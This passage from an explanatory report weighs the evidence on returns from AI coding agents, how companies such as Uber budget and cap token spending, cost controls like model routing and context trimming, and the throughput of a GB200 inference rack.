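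However, the engineers chose whether to adopt the tools, and people may pick up a new tool just as they start a busy stretch of coding. Microsoft also sells one of the two products.

Whether a 24% gain is worthwhile depends on what it costs. Suppose an engineer costs $15,000 a month and every merged change is worth the same. The extra changes are then worth $3,600 a month. Spending $600 a month on tokens to get them would return six times its cost, while spending the $7,200 per employee that the top 1% of Ramp's customers spend would lose money. Murphy-Hill and colleagues caution that a merged change is not the same as the value it delivers.

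He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed one software company for longer. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI.

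Very little changed when the company announced its goal, but it reached the target in the tenth month. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they first used AI and kept rising with experience, to about 1.5 times the earlier level under the strictest comparison. Since that is less than double, something other than AI may account for part of the company's doubling in output. Developers didn't raise their output by splitting work into smaller pieces, since the added pull requests were larger than before. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain.

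This company put no limit on tokens and encouraged people to experiment, so He and colleagues regard its gains as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average. The gains were concentrated in newer projects and barely appeared in old code, so a bank whose systems date from the 1990s should expect smaller ones.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), an August working paper, covers many more companies. It uses 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, from 718 firms that adopted AI at different times. Both coding assistants and agents made coding more productive, but the gains didn't fully carry through to software output or employment. With agents, reviews took longer, more changes needed revision and reviewers left more comments.

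Jellyfish, which supplied the data, says an earlier version covering 500 companies found no significant increase in the number of features shipped. That claim is a little more credible because the result doesn't help Jellyfish, whose customers are trying to justify their spending on AI.

### From code to released software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measures how the gain from AI shrinks between writing code and releasing software. The researchers studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers between 2022 and 2026, using public activity and Microsoft's records of who used which tools. Because most developers now use some AI, current non-users make a poor comparison group, so the researchers matched each new user with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier.

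The table gives the estimated effect of adopting all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

| What the developer produces | Output relative to no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
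| Releases | 1.3 times |

A company that measured its agents' output in lines of code would record a more than seventeenfold increase, but its customers would see 30% more releases. Each release can contain more than it used to, so the count may understate the gain. However, the researchers also found more new apps across four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, but no increase in how much people used them in the apps' first three months.

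Adopters chose when to start, and matching on past activity can't fully correct for that. The data also leave out software that companies write for internal use, where much of the spending on agents presumably goes.

### Sales and revenue

Some of the largest gains in revenue come from very small businesses. In the November working paper *AI as Shared Business Infrastructure*, Barwick, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied sellers on a leading Chinese e-commerce platform, which built generative AI into its shop-management software in 2024. Adopting the AI raised monthly sales by 51.6% among sellers with annual sales below 5 million yuan (about $700,000). The increase came mostly from more orders, and the smallest sellers gained the most.

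Because sellers chose whether to use the tools, Barwick and colleagues matched adopters with similar non-adopters, then confirmed the result with a second statistical method. They also checked whether adopters were taking customers from other sellers. In product categories where buyers and sellers had lacked good information, existing sellers' sales rose and more new sellers entered, so at least some of the growth was new business.

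The platform had developed the models centrally and given every seller ready-to-use applications, so shop owners needed neither engineers nor an expensive set-up, unlike a large company that builds its own agents. The 51.6% rise was also in sales, not profit, which depends on what the sellers paid for stock, advertising and delivery.

American data show a smaller and less even effect. *Small businesses that use AI regularly made about $47,000 more* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports on JPMorganChase Institute data covering 124,000 small businesses. Regular users made about $47,000 more in the first year, but firms at least eight years old gained nothing. Older firms may find it harder to change how they work, much as the software company in He and colleagues' study gained little in its old code. Another possible explanation is that young businesses with good prospects are quicker to try AI.

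*A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) linked Ramp's spending records to workforce data for 21,559 American firms. Employment grew by about 10% after adoption at the firms that invested most in AI, and didn't change significantly at those that spent little. Headcount isn't a measure of return, however, and firms that expect to expand may spend more on both people and AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that firms using AI across more of the business tend to perform better, but here too, growth may have led firms to use more AI.

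Any effect of AI on the whole economy is still hard to see. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), Federal Reserve Board staff judged that AI's effect on US productivity growth had so far been small, and that the recent pickup probably had older causes. They finished most of the analysis in June 2026, when most firms used AI lightly or not at all, so large gains at a minority of firms would barely move the national average.

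### Tests of whole jobs

Another approach is to give an agent a complete piece of paid work and ask whether a client would accept it. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects and measures how often the agent's result is judged at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

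The agents' success rate rose 16-fold in 13 months, from 2.5% to 41%, which makes delegating work to them more likely to save money. By the break-even formula, an agent with a 41% chance of success saves money if its tokens and a person's review together cost less than 41% of the freelancer's fee. At 2.5%, even a fairly quick review would have cost more than the agent saved.

Freelance projects are easier to hand over than most jobs, because the client has written down what they want and supplied the files. In a company, much of that information is in old emails or colleagues' heads.

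Epoch AI instead gave six models real tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the highest scores on Epoch AI's index of general capabilities. The test covered only one small research organisation's kind of work, but the people judging the results knew what they needed. An agent below that standard can still be worth using if somebody can correct its work cheaply.

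### AI research and other science

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Large returns should appear early at AI developers, because they have the best models, skilled users and strong reasons to use agents well. According to Decrypt, the company's internal index of model capabilities had kept rising at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored unusually high, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

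Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, sounded more positive in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The October report is stronger evidence because it is based on a measured trend. But a steady trend doesn't prove that AI contributed nothing, since progress might have slowed without it.

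METR reached a different result at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's 11-week assessment, in which a small team reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

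That estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other developers are included. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

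Scientists in other fields report saving a lot of time. In September 2026, Codreanu and colleagues, from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, published a survey of 637 scientists in the US and UK, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 25% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had shrunk, but about 41% said it had grown, and more ideas are of little benefit to scientists who already have more than they can test.

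Usage data fit this account. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 academic scientists. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's use. The scientists asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of requests, which uses up some of the time saved. The study comes from OpenAI, and all the scientists had enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers, so the findings describe willing users.

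### What executives and workers report

Surveys give the weakest evidence about the size of returns, and their results can seem to contradict one another. IBM found that 79% of executives see gains from AI but only 29% can measure the returns confidently, so at least half see gains that they cannot measure confidently.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia. About 69% of their firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported that it had not affected employment or productivity over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

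The two surveys don't necessarily conflict, because an executive can notice that AI speeds up some reports and still see no change in the whole firm's productivity. Executives also answered the larger survey between November 2025 and January 2026, according to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, before agents had spread widely.

Most of the firms in such surveys spend very little on AI. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 American executives and described adoption as widespread but shallow, consisting mostly of subscriptions. The median firm had 118 employees and planned to spend $35,000 on AI in 2026, or roughly $300 per employee. On average, the executives credited AI with raising labour productivity by 1.8% in 2025 and expected a 3.0% increase in 2026. These figures are weak evidence of what a company would gain from spending thousands of dollars per employee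 each month.

An average can also combine large gains with losses. A McKinsey study from August 2026, cited in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026), reports that 25% of organisations at least doubled their productivity, while 30% saw it fall. If both figures are accurate, a company can infer very little about its own prospects from an average gain.

People who use AI every day can misjudge its effect too. In METR's first trial, developers overestimated AI's effect on their working time by an average of 40 percentage points. METR therefore asked 349 technical workers in a later survey about the value of their work as well as their speed (METR, 2026). The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median reported gain in value was only 1.4- to 2-fold, depending on the question.

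METR illustrates the gap with a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard. Building it without AI would have taken much longer, so the speed-up is large, but the dashboard isn't very important to the project. Some of the reported value is probably also inflated. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more measures. It could see published work from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

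METR's employees, who know about this bias, reported the smallest gains of any group. Surveys are better at showing how many people use AI, which tasks they give it and how opinions change when researchers repeat the same question. A company that wants to know its return has to measure output.

### Why time saved may not reach profit

Suppose AI saves an employee five hours a week, worth $400 in wages, and uses $100 of tokens. The company still pays the same salary, so its profit falls by $100 unless the employee uses those hours for something customers will pay for or the company can cut another expense.

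Even when people use the time well, the work that AI doesn't speed up limits the gain. METR (2026) gives a formula for this in its analysis of AI researchers. Let β be the share of time that a researcher spent on coding before AI, and g the factor by which AI speeds coding up. The number σ measures how easily extra code can make up for a lack of other work, such as planning experiments or interpreting results. If the researcher divides the available time in the best way, total output rises by a factor of:

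U = [βg^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

If σ is 0, the two kinds of work are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. As σ rises, extra code becomes a better substitute for other work. The table assumes that coding took half the time. The formula doesn't work at σ = 1, so its limit, g^β, applies instead.

| σ | Output if coding is 3 times as fast | Output if coding takes no time |
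|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 times | 2.0 times |
| 0.25 | 1.55 times | 2.5 times |
| 1 | 1.73 times | no limit |
| 2 | 2.00 times | no limit |

METR says it doesn't know which value is right for AI research. Demirer and colleagues estimate 0.25 for a closely related quantity, which measures how easily AI's output and human effort can substitute for each other at each stage of software production. At that value, a model that coded instantly would raise this researcher's output only 2.5-fold.

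Review is the clearest bottleneck in the software studies. At the company that set out to double its output, each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests as before. Automated tools soon reviewed more of the changes than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The company measured its extra output by counting merged changes, which did not account for the reduced scrutiny.

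The effect on quality is less clear. O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* cites an analysis by CircleCI, which sells software for building and testing code automatically. Across 28 million automated runs, activity rose by 59%, but for the median team the number of runs on the main version of its code fell by 7%. Only 70.8% of builds succeeded, the lowest rate in five years. But a study by He and colleagues found that reversals and later fixes stayed flat. Some teams may be doing extra work to catch bad code before it gets into the product.

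Some gains never appear in a count of finished products because companies use them for other things. Jellyfish suggests that engineers may spend the time they save on more testing, more careful reviews or old problems in the code. It also notes that many companies keep AI away from their most valuable projects because they consider the risk too high. More testing could lead to fewer failures later, but an agent that only works on minor bugs will have a limited effect on revenue, however well it fixes them.

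### Late returns and old models

Optimists reply that returns from a new technology often arrive late. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026) describes the "productivity J-curve", an idea from the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson. A company first has to redesign its processes and train its staff. This work costs money immediately but produces nothing that the statistics count as output, so measured productivity can stagnate or fall before it rises. Baslandze and colleagues also suspect that the extra revenue has been delayed.

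Some direct evidence supports this argument. Developers in He and colleagues' study kept improving as they gained experience, and the employment growth that Kharazian and colleagues measured also emerged gradually. But people can explain away any disappointing result by promising later returns. Researchers can test the argument by checking whether companies that adopted early and reorganised pull ahead of similar companies that only bought the tools.

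The second part of the reply is that most studies describe models that companies no longer use. The data from Microsoft and from He and colleagues end in April 2026, and METR's second trial began in August 2025. The Remote Labor Index shows that agents have improved a great deal since then. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports that Demirer and colleagues expect better AI to ease the human bottlenecks too. That would require agents trustworthy enough to take over some of the reviewing and releasing, because faster coding alone would only increase the amount of code waiting for review and release.

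So far, better models haven't reliably raised measured output. Hua found no significant increase after five upgrades, and He and colleagues found no clearly larger gain after three major releases, although their data didn't record which model each developer used. But Hua's data end in early October 2026, a month before Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2 had scored about twice as high as Opus 5.5 on the Remote Labor Index.

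## How companies budget for tokens and limit them

In early 2026, many companies treated token use as a sign of productivity because the return on agents is hard to measure. By the summer, several of them were limiting token use.

### Tokenmaxxing

People in the technology industry call using as many tokens as possible "tokenmaxxing". At Meta, an employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics", after Anthropic's Claude. It listed the 250 heaviest users among more than 85,000 employees, according to a report by The Information quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*. Employees used 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and The Decoder reports that some left agents running for hours to raise their token counts. At 50 cents per million tokens, a typical price for agent work with caching, those tokens would cost about $30 million.

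Some executives encouraged heavy token use. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that process tokens, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer earning $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 worth of tokens.

The Meta leaderboard went offline two days after the news broke. Meta told Fortune (2026) that the employee had taken it down without being asked. At Amazon, employees gave agents useless tasks to climb a similar ranking, and the company scrapped the ranking. "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI," a senior vice-president reportedly told staff (Fortune, 2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *Tokenminimizing* that AT&T, Meta, Uber and Walmart were capping employees' AI use by mid-June.

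### Uber's budget

Uber also ranked its engineers by how much AI they used. In April its chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, told The Information that the budget he had expected to need for 2026 was "blown away already". *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months* (Angelo, 2026) describes this as the budget for AI coding tools.

In May Andrew Macdonald, Uber's president and chief operating officer, said it was very hard to connect the company's use of Claude Code with useful new features for customers. "That link is not there yet," he said. But Dara Khosrowshahi, the chief executive, said that month that the tools gave employees "superpowers" and that autonomous agents built about 10% of the company's committed code. Neither gave a figure for the return.

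Uber then limited each employee to $1,500 of tokens per month for each coding tool, a spokesperson confirmed in Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026). In August, Uber engineer Medisetty detailed the company's other measures in *Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale* (2026). Medisetty reports that weekly agent requests had grown 9.4-fold since February, while total AI spending had been roughly stable since April. With the model held constant, the cost per 1,000 requests was almost 34% below its peak.

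Comparing a cost with its peak makes the improvement look as large as possible. A 34% fall also offsets only a 1.5-fold rise in requests, so if requests grew much more than that after April, Uber must have saved the rest in other ways, such as moving work to cheaper models.

Stable spending can still be far over budget. If Uber used up its annual budget in four months and kept spending at April's rate, it would spend about three times that budget or more by the end of the year. This estimate is rough because the total includes more than coding tools.

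### Microsoft and other overruns

Microsoft gave thousands of employees access to Claude Code in December 2025, then decided to cancel most of the licences. The Decoder, citing The Verge, reports that the decision affected the division responsible for Windows, Microsoft 365 and Teams, which was due to stop using Claude Code by late June. Officially, Microsoft wanted to standardise on its own Copilot CLI, but sources said saving money before the end of the financial year was a major factor.

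Microsoft's decision to replace Claude Code with Copilot CLI is weak evidence that Claude Code wasn't worth the cost, because Microsoft sells Copilot CLI. Copilot CLI had fewer features than Claude Code and was less popular with the developers. Microsoft's study had found that engineers who adopted either tool merged about 24% more pull requests.

Evidence of how many companies overspent is mostly anecdotal. The FinOps Foundation is an association for people who manage technology spending. Its executive director, J.R. Storment, said at a conference in June that many companies had described already being three times over their token budgets (CIO Dive, 2026). Storment didn't name the companies or say how many. The foundation offers training in cost control, so it benefits from concern about overruns.

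### Setting the budget

The FinOps Foundation's *Managing AI Token Costs from Direct Model Provider APIs* recommends measuring each application's use for 30 to 60 days and then setting a budget of, for example, 110–120% of that level, with alerts at 80% and 100%. It also recommends revising token forecasts more often than forecasts for cloud services.

How often a company needs to revise its token budget depends on how fast its usage grows. Uber's requests doubled about every two months between February and August. At that pace, if the cost per request stayed the same, a budget set at 120% of current spending would be too small after about two weeks.

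*Who sets the AI budget?* (Morley, 2026) reports a private discussion among experienced cost managers, who disagreed less about forecasting methods than about who should set the budget. Engineers asked to estimate their needs won't request ten or fifty times as much as last year, even if the company plans that much more agent work. Finance departments see the whole bill but can't tell how much of it is waste. The group concluded that engineers and finance departments have to set the budget together. Several participants sign only one-year contracts, because prices and products change too quickly to commit for longer.

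### What the controls act on

Medisetty breaks Uber's bill into six factors:

spending = users × sessions per user × turns per session × requests per turn × tokens per request × price per token

A turn is one message from the user and everything the agent does in response. A request is one call to the model, which is one round of the agent's loop. Uber wants the first two factors to grow, so it tries to reduce the other four. Because the factors multiply, cutting each of those four by 20% would cut the bill by 59%.

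The FinOps Foundation lists typical savings for the main controls, without giving the data behind them:

| Control | Typical saving |
|---|---|
| Choosing cheaper models and routing work to them | 60–90% |
| Batch processing | about 50% |
| Managing the context | 20–60% |
| Limiting the length of output | 10–40% |
| Volume and commitment discounts | 10–30% |

Each saving applies to only part of the bill. In the 50-round session priced earlier, output accounts for about a quarter of the cost, so cutting output by 10–40% would save only 3–11% of the total.

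### Visibility by team and task

A model provider's bill breaks down use by API key, project or workspace at most. To see where its money went, a company can give each team and application its own key. It can also send all requests through a gateway, a program that labels each request with the user, team and task before passing it on.

Uber shows engineers the running cost of a session in their terminal, and a dashboard flags 16 wasteful patterns. In Medisetty's example, a user spent $4,162 over 433 sessions. The cache hit rate was 95%, but the misses cost $1,098, or 26% of the total. The dashboard estimated possible savings of $1,214.

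Tracking token costs saves money only if somebody acts on the figures, and tracking them by person can distort behaviour, as the leaderboards did. One manager in Morley's discussion therefore has a shared tool handle simple tickets, so that the tokens count against the tool instead of a person. Outside engineering, costs are hard to compare with results because a marketing team, for example, often has no record of accepted work.

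Token bills don't include databases, monitoring and other supporting systems, which the FinOps Foundation estimates often make up 40–60% of an AI feature's cost.

In the Tokenomics Foundation's *State of Tokenomics, September 2026* (2026), a survey with 472 responses, 43% named proving value as a challenge, the most common answer. Organisations with somebody clearly responsible for AI spending were 3.7 times as likely to show its value to the finance chief, though well-run companies may be better at both assigning responsibility and showing value. The foundation's early supporters include Google, Microsoft, Accenture and KPMG, according to Nhem's *FinOps X 2026 Day 1 Keynote* (2026), so companies that sell AI or advice about it have a stake in its work.

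### Caps and approvals

A cap limits how much a person, team or application can spend. It is the only control here that guarantees a maximum bill, if the software blocks requests at the limit. Providers' own rate limits often don't guarantee one, because they restrict tokens per minute rather than dollars per month.

Uber's $1,500 monthly limit would pay for about 375 sessions of 100 rounds on Opus 5.5, or 18 per working day, so it mainly affects people who run several agents or use more expensive models. The median OpenAI researcher, who was using more than $600 of tokens a day in mid-August, would reach the limit by the third working day of the month.

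Willison (2026) calculates that an engineer who used two tools up to the limit would spend $36,000 a year, about 11% of the median pay package for Uber's software engineers in the US. If the extra work is worth as much as the engineer's usual work, a productivity gain of about 11% would cover the cost.

The main objection to caps is that they may stop the most valuable work first. An engineer whose agents use $3,000 of tokens a month might save the company $12,000. If the savings are proportional to the spending, a $1,500 cap would cut token spending by $1,500 but lose $6,000 of those savings. Another engineer who spends the same $3,000 and saves the company only $1,000 would face the same cap.

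That makes a fixed cap a poor permanent rule, but allowing unlimited use means assuming that heavy spending is a sign of valuable work. Bai and colleagues' experiment suggests that it often isn't, since the most expensive runs were little or no more accurate. With a cap that a manager can raise quickly, someone has to ask what the money is buying, but worthwhile work can continue. A stricter limit makes sense for unattended agents, where a fault can keep using tokens until somebody notices.

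Uber seems to have moved towards a flexible limit. Medisetty describes one allowance shared across the tools that engineers use directly. Alerts go out at 50%, 80% and 100% of the allowance, and engineers need a manager's approval to get more. Sharing the allowance prevents people from getting around a limit by switching tools.

One of Morley's participants instead gives larger allowances to people who have shown they use tokens productively. This protects the best users, but it puts newcomers at a disadvantage and requires a measure of productivity that employees can't easily game.

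### Routing easy work to cheaper models

A router sends each task to the cheapest model likely to do it well. The FinOps Foundation says a provider's best model can cost 50 to 100 times as much per token as its smallest. In the September survey, 86% of respondents were using or evaluating a router.

Suppose a company has 1,000 tasks that would each cost $4 on an expensive model, about the price of a 100-round session on Opus 5.5. The router sends the 700 easiest to a model that costs 40 cents per task. The expensive model would have completed all 700, but the cheaper one fails on 20% of them, and the router then sends those 140 to the expensive model.

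| | Cost |
|---|---|
| 300 hard tasks on the expensive model | $1,200 |
| 700 easy tasks on the cheap model | $280 |
| 140 failures repeated on the expensive model | $560 |
| Total with routing | $2,040 |
| Total without routing | $4,000 |

Routing saves $1,960, or 49%, if an automatic test catches the failures for free. If a person has to find them, each failure also requires an extra review. At $10 per review, the saving shrinks to $560. At $30, routing costs $2,240 more than it saves.

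In general, with S as the cost of the expensive model, s as the cost of the cheap one and r as the cost of a review, routing a task saves money if the cheap model's failure rate is below:

(S − s)/(S + r)

At these prices, the limit is 90% if checking is free, 26% if a review costs $10 and 11% if it costs $30. Routing therefore suits work that software can check, such as code with good tests, and helps little when review is the main cost.

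Uber tests models on its own work before switching. For its code-review agent, it built a benchmark from real pull requests with known bugs, then compared ten configurations on how many bugs they found, how many false alarms they raised and what they cost. The configuration it chose was cheaper and more accurate than its predecessor. Uber also sets a cheaper model as the default for subagents, which Medisetty calls its most effective default setting.

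Switching models can break instructions and checks that depend on the old one. Switching mid-session also loses the discount on cached input, since the new model has to process the whole context itself. Automatic routers can also pick an unsuitable model. One of Morley's participants found that a coding tool in automatic mode was using a top model for trivial jobs such as switching to another branch of the code.

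### Shorter contexts

Long contexts cost money in every round, so a company can save by keeping unnecessary text out of them. Uber's harnesses shorten the history once it reaches 400,000 tokens, even for models that accept a million.

Companies can also reduce the tokens used by tool descriptions. Uber's agents had more than 100 tools installed and began each session with 50,000 to 70,000 tokens of descriptions. Adding 60,000 tokens to the start of the 50-round session on Opus 5.5 would raise its cost by 59%, from $1.51 to $2.40, even with caching. Uber now lets agents search for a tool when they need it, which eliminates almost all of this overhead.

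Its agents can also write a short script that queries a database and returns only a summary, so they don't have to read every intermediate response. Medisetty tested five queries with and without a script. On four of them, the script cut token use by 55–71%, but saved at most 1,300 tokens per query. The fifth query returned a wide table, and the script cut its token use from 1.4 million tokens to 900 tokens. Most of the benefit may therefore come from keeping agents from reading a few very large results.

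As in the earlier experiment with trimmed tool results, finding the missing text again may cost more than the shorter context saves.

### Stopping runs that make no progress

An agent can get stuck repeating the same search or failing the same test. If it used tokens as fast as Peter Steinberger's agents, one stuck agent would cost about $50 over 12 hours at standard prices, and a hundred would cost about $5,000. The FinOps Foundation warns that agents that call themselves repeatedly can use millions of tokens in minutes, so daily totals may reveal the problem too late. It recommends monitoring each application's tokens per minute and setting retry limits before deploying an agent.

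A harness can stop a run after a set number of rounds or dollars, or when the agent keeps opening the same files without changing the result. The money already spent shouldn't affect whether to continue. If another $5 of tokens has a 2% chance of finishing a task that would cost $180 by hand, the expected benefit is $3.60, less than the $5, so the run should stop. Nobody knows that chance exactly, and a low limit will end some runs just before they succeed.

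Giving agents better information at the start can prevent some of these runs. In one comparison at Uber, an agent with access to a map of the company's code and data found the right table in 38 seconds. The same model without the map started two subagents, hit three errors and gave a wrong answer after 20 minutes. This is a single example chosen by the team that built the map.

### Batch processing

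Providers charge about half price for batches of requests that can wait, because they can process the requests when their chips are less busy. The discount suits jobs such as sorting thousands of documents, where each answer takes one request.

Batch processing suits agents less well, because each round depends on the one before. If every batch took an hour, a 50-round session would take about two days. The cached context could also expire between rounds. Without caching, the session on Opus 5.5 costs $12.20. The batch discount would halve that to $6.10, which is still about four times the $1.51 it costs with caching and no batch discount.

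### Open-weight models on owned hardware

A company can also download an open-weight model and run it on its own machines. It then pays no charge per token, but it has to pay for the hardware, power and staff whether or not anyone uses the model:

cost per million tokens = annual cost / (millions of tokens the machines could process in a year × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of that capacity the company uses. The table shows a hypothetical system that costs $200,000 a year and could process a trillion tokens.

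| Utilisation | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|
| 100% | $0.20 |
| 80% | $0.25 |
| 50% | $0.40 |
| 30% | $0.67 |
| 10% | $2.00 |

If an outside host charges 40 cents per million tokens for the same model, the company saves money by running the model itself only above 50% utilisation. Office work alone is unlikely to reach that level, since machines that are fully busy for 50 hours a week and idle otherwise average 30%. Running batch jobs at night would raise utilisation. The FinOps Foundation gives a similar break-even range, 50–80%, for capacity that customers reserve from a provider.

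The fair comparison for owned machines is an outside host running the same model. Comparing them with the API price of Claude or GPT-6.2 Astra would attribute savings to the hardware that actually come from choosing a cheaper model. Hosts can combine many customers' requests, which keeps their machines busier. Owned hardware may still make sense if a company can't send its data outside, but it commits the company to the equipment for years and leaves agents waiting when demand exceeds capacity.

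A company can use an open-weight model without owning the hardware to run it. Mills (2026) reports in *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* that Uber's technology chief lists experiments with such models among the reasons for the company's lower costs, but doesn't mention Uber buying hardware to run them.

### Will coding agents cost more than developers?

In a June press release, the consultancy Gartner (2026) forecast that AI coding costs will exceed the average developer's salary by 2028. It expects light users to use the tools more, metered pricing to replace seat licences, and model prices to rise as AI companies try to recover their investments. The release doesn't include a cost per developer, a salary figure or a method, so nobody can check the calculation. Gartner also sells advice on controlling these costs.

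Some people have already passed that point. *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Bryan Catanzaro, a vice-president at Nvidia, said computing cost far more than the employees on his team. But his team does deep-learning research, so its computing costs probably include much more than coding agents. At API prices, the median OpenAI researcher's use in mid-August would cost about $150,000 over a year of 250 working days, comparable to many American developers' salaries.

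The average developer is a long way from that. Uber's limit for two tools would have to rise about ninefold to match its engineers' median pay. Spending could grow that much by 2028, since total spending by OpenRouter's customers grew 7.6-fold in ten months of 2026. But much of that growth may have come from new customers rather than from each customer spending more.

Gartner's assumption of rising prices also looks doubtful. The average price that American businesses paid per token fell by 41% between March and September 2026. In another study, cited by Angelo, Gartner expects the cost to AI companies of running highly sophisticated models to fall by 90% between 2025 and 2030, although it doubts that the companies will pass on all of the saving.

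Employers can also refuse to pay. Most companies would have to keep raising their limits for average spending to reach a developer's salary, and they have little reason to do so unless the agents produce enough to justify it. But the forecast could also come true if companies cut developers. A company that halved its number of developers and kept the same token bill would double its AI cost per developer without spending more on AI.

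## How many agents a rack of chips can serve

How many agents a rack of AI chips can serve depends heavily on how much context each agent carries. In Epoch AI's model of the world's chips, output with 128,000 input tokens per request is a fortieth of output with 8,000. Real agents avoid much of that loss by reusing earlier results, but storing those results takes a lot of memory.

### Prefill and decode

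Inference has two stages. The model first processes all the input tokens in parallel, which is called prefill, and then writes the output one token at a time, which is called decode. In both stages, the chip has to move the model's weights from the fast memory packaged with it, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), to its arithmetic units.

A language model relates each token to the tokens before it, in a step called attention. To do this, it computes two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every token. Later tokens need the same numbers, so prefill saves them in the KV cache, and decode adds to the cache with each token it writes. Providers can discount cached input because they keep this cache between requests.

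A chip can calculate and move data at the same time, so the slower of the two determines its speed. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips can do about 1,250 arithmetic operations in the time it takes to read one byte from HBM. In prefill, the chips use each weight they read for thousands of input tokens, so arithmetic is the limit. In decode for a single user, they use each weight for one token, which with four-bit weights means four operations per byte. The arithmetic units are then idle most of the time while data is read from memory.

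### Batching

Providers use the chips' idle arithmetic capacity by batching, which means serving many users with each read of the model's weights. The *AI Inference Glossary* from SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches AI chips, compares this to putting several passengers on one bus.

Larger batches produce more tokens in total but fewer for each user. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) gives an example from the industry benchmark MLPerf Endpoints, using systems with Vera Rubin chips, Nvidia's successor to its Blackwell generation.

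| | 5 requests at once | 1,536 requests at once |
|---|---|---|
| Total output tokens per second | 804 | 48,929 |
| Output tokens per second for each user | 161 | 32 |
| Wait for the first token (90% of requests are faster) | 0.2 seconds | 9.2 seconds |

Total output rose 61-fold, while each user's speed fell by 80%. Batching also has a limit that matters for agents. Users share the model's weights, but the chips have to reread each user's separate KV cache for every token they generate for that user.

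### A model of one rack

Epoch AI used these principles to estimate how many tokens the world's chips could serve. It starts with one rack of 72 GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6, an open-weight Chinese model with a trillion weights, of which it uses 32 billion for any one token. Each request has 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. If the rack serves B users at once, a full cycle of prefill and decode needs the following times, in milliseconds:

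| | Prefill | Decode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1B | 0.5B | 1.5B |
| Moving data | 0.9 + 0.0005B | 868 + 0.5B | 869 + 0.5B |

The largest entries are easy to check. Each input token takes two operations per active weight, or 64 billion operations in total. At the rack's speed of 720 quadrillion operations per second, 8,000 tokens take 0.7 milliseconds. Attention raises this to about 1 millisecond per user.

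Each decode pass reads 500 gigabytes of weights, which takes 0.87 milliseconds at the rack's 576 terabytes per second. Writing 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 passes, so reading the weights takes 868 milliseconds, however many users share the passes. Each pass also reads about 280 megabytes of KV cache per user, which adds 0.5 milliseconds per user over the whole answer.

While the rack decodes one batch, its idle arithmetic units can start on the prefill of the next. This technique, chunked prefill, means that the cycle takes only as long as the slower resource:

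cycle time = the larger of 1.5B and 869 + 0.5B

The rack writes 1,000B tokens per cycle, which gives these speeds:

| Users | Cycle time | Tokens per second, whole rack | Tokens per second, each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.92 seconds | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 400 | 1.07 seconds | 374,000 | 935 |
| 869 | 1.30 seconds | 667,000 | 767 |
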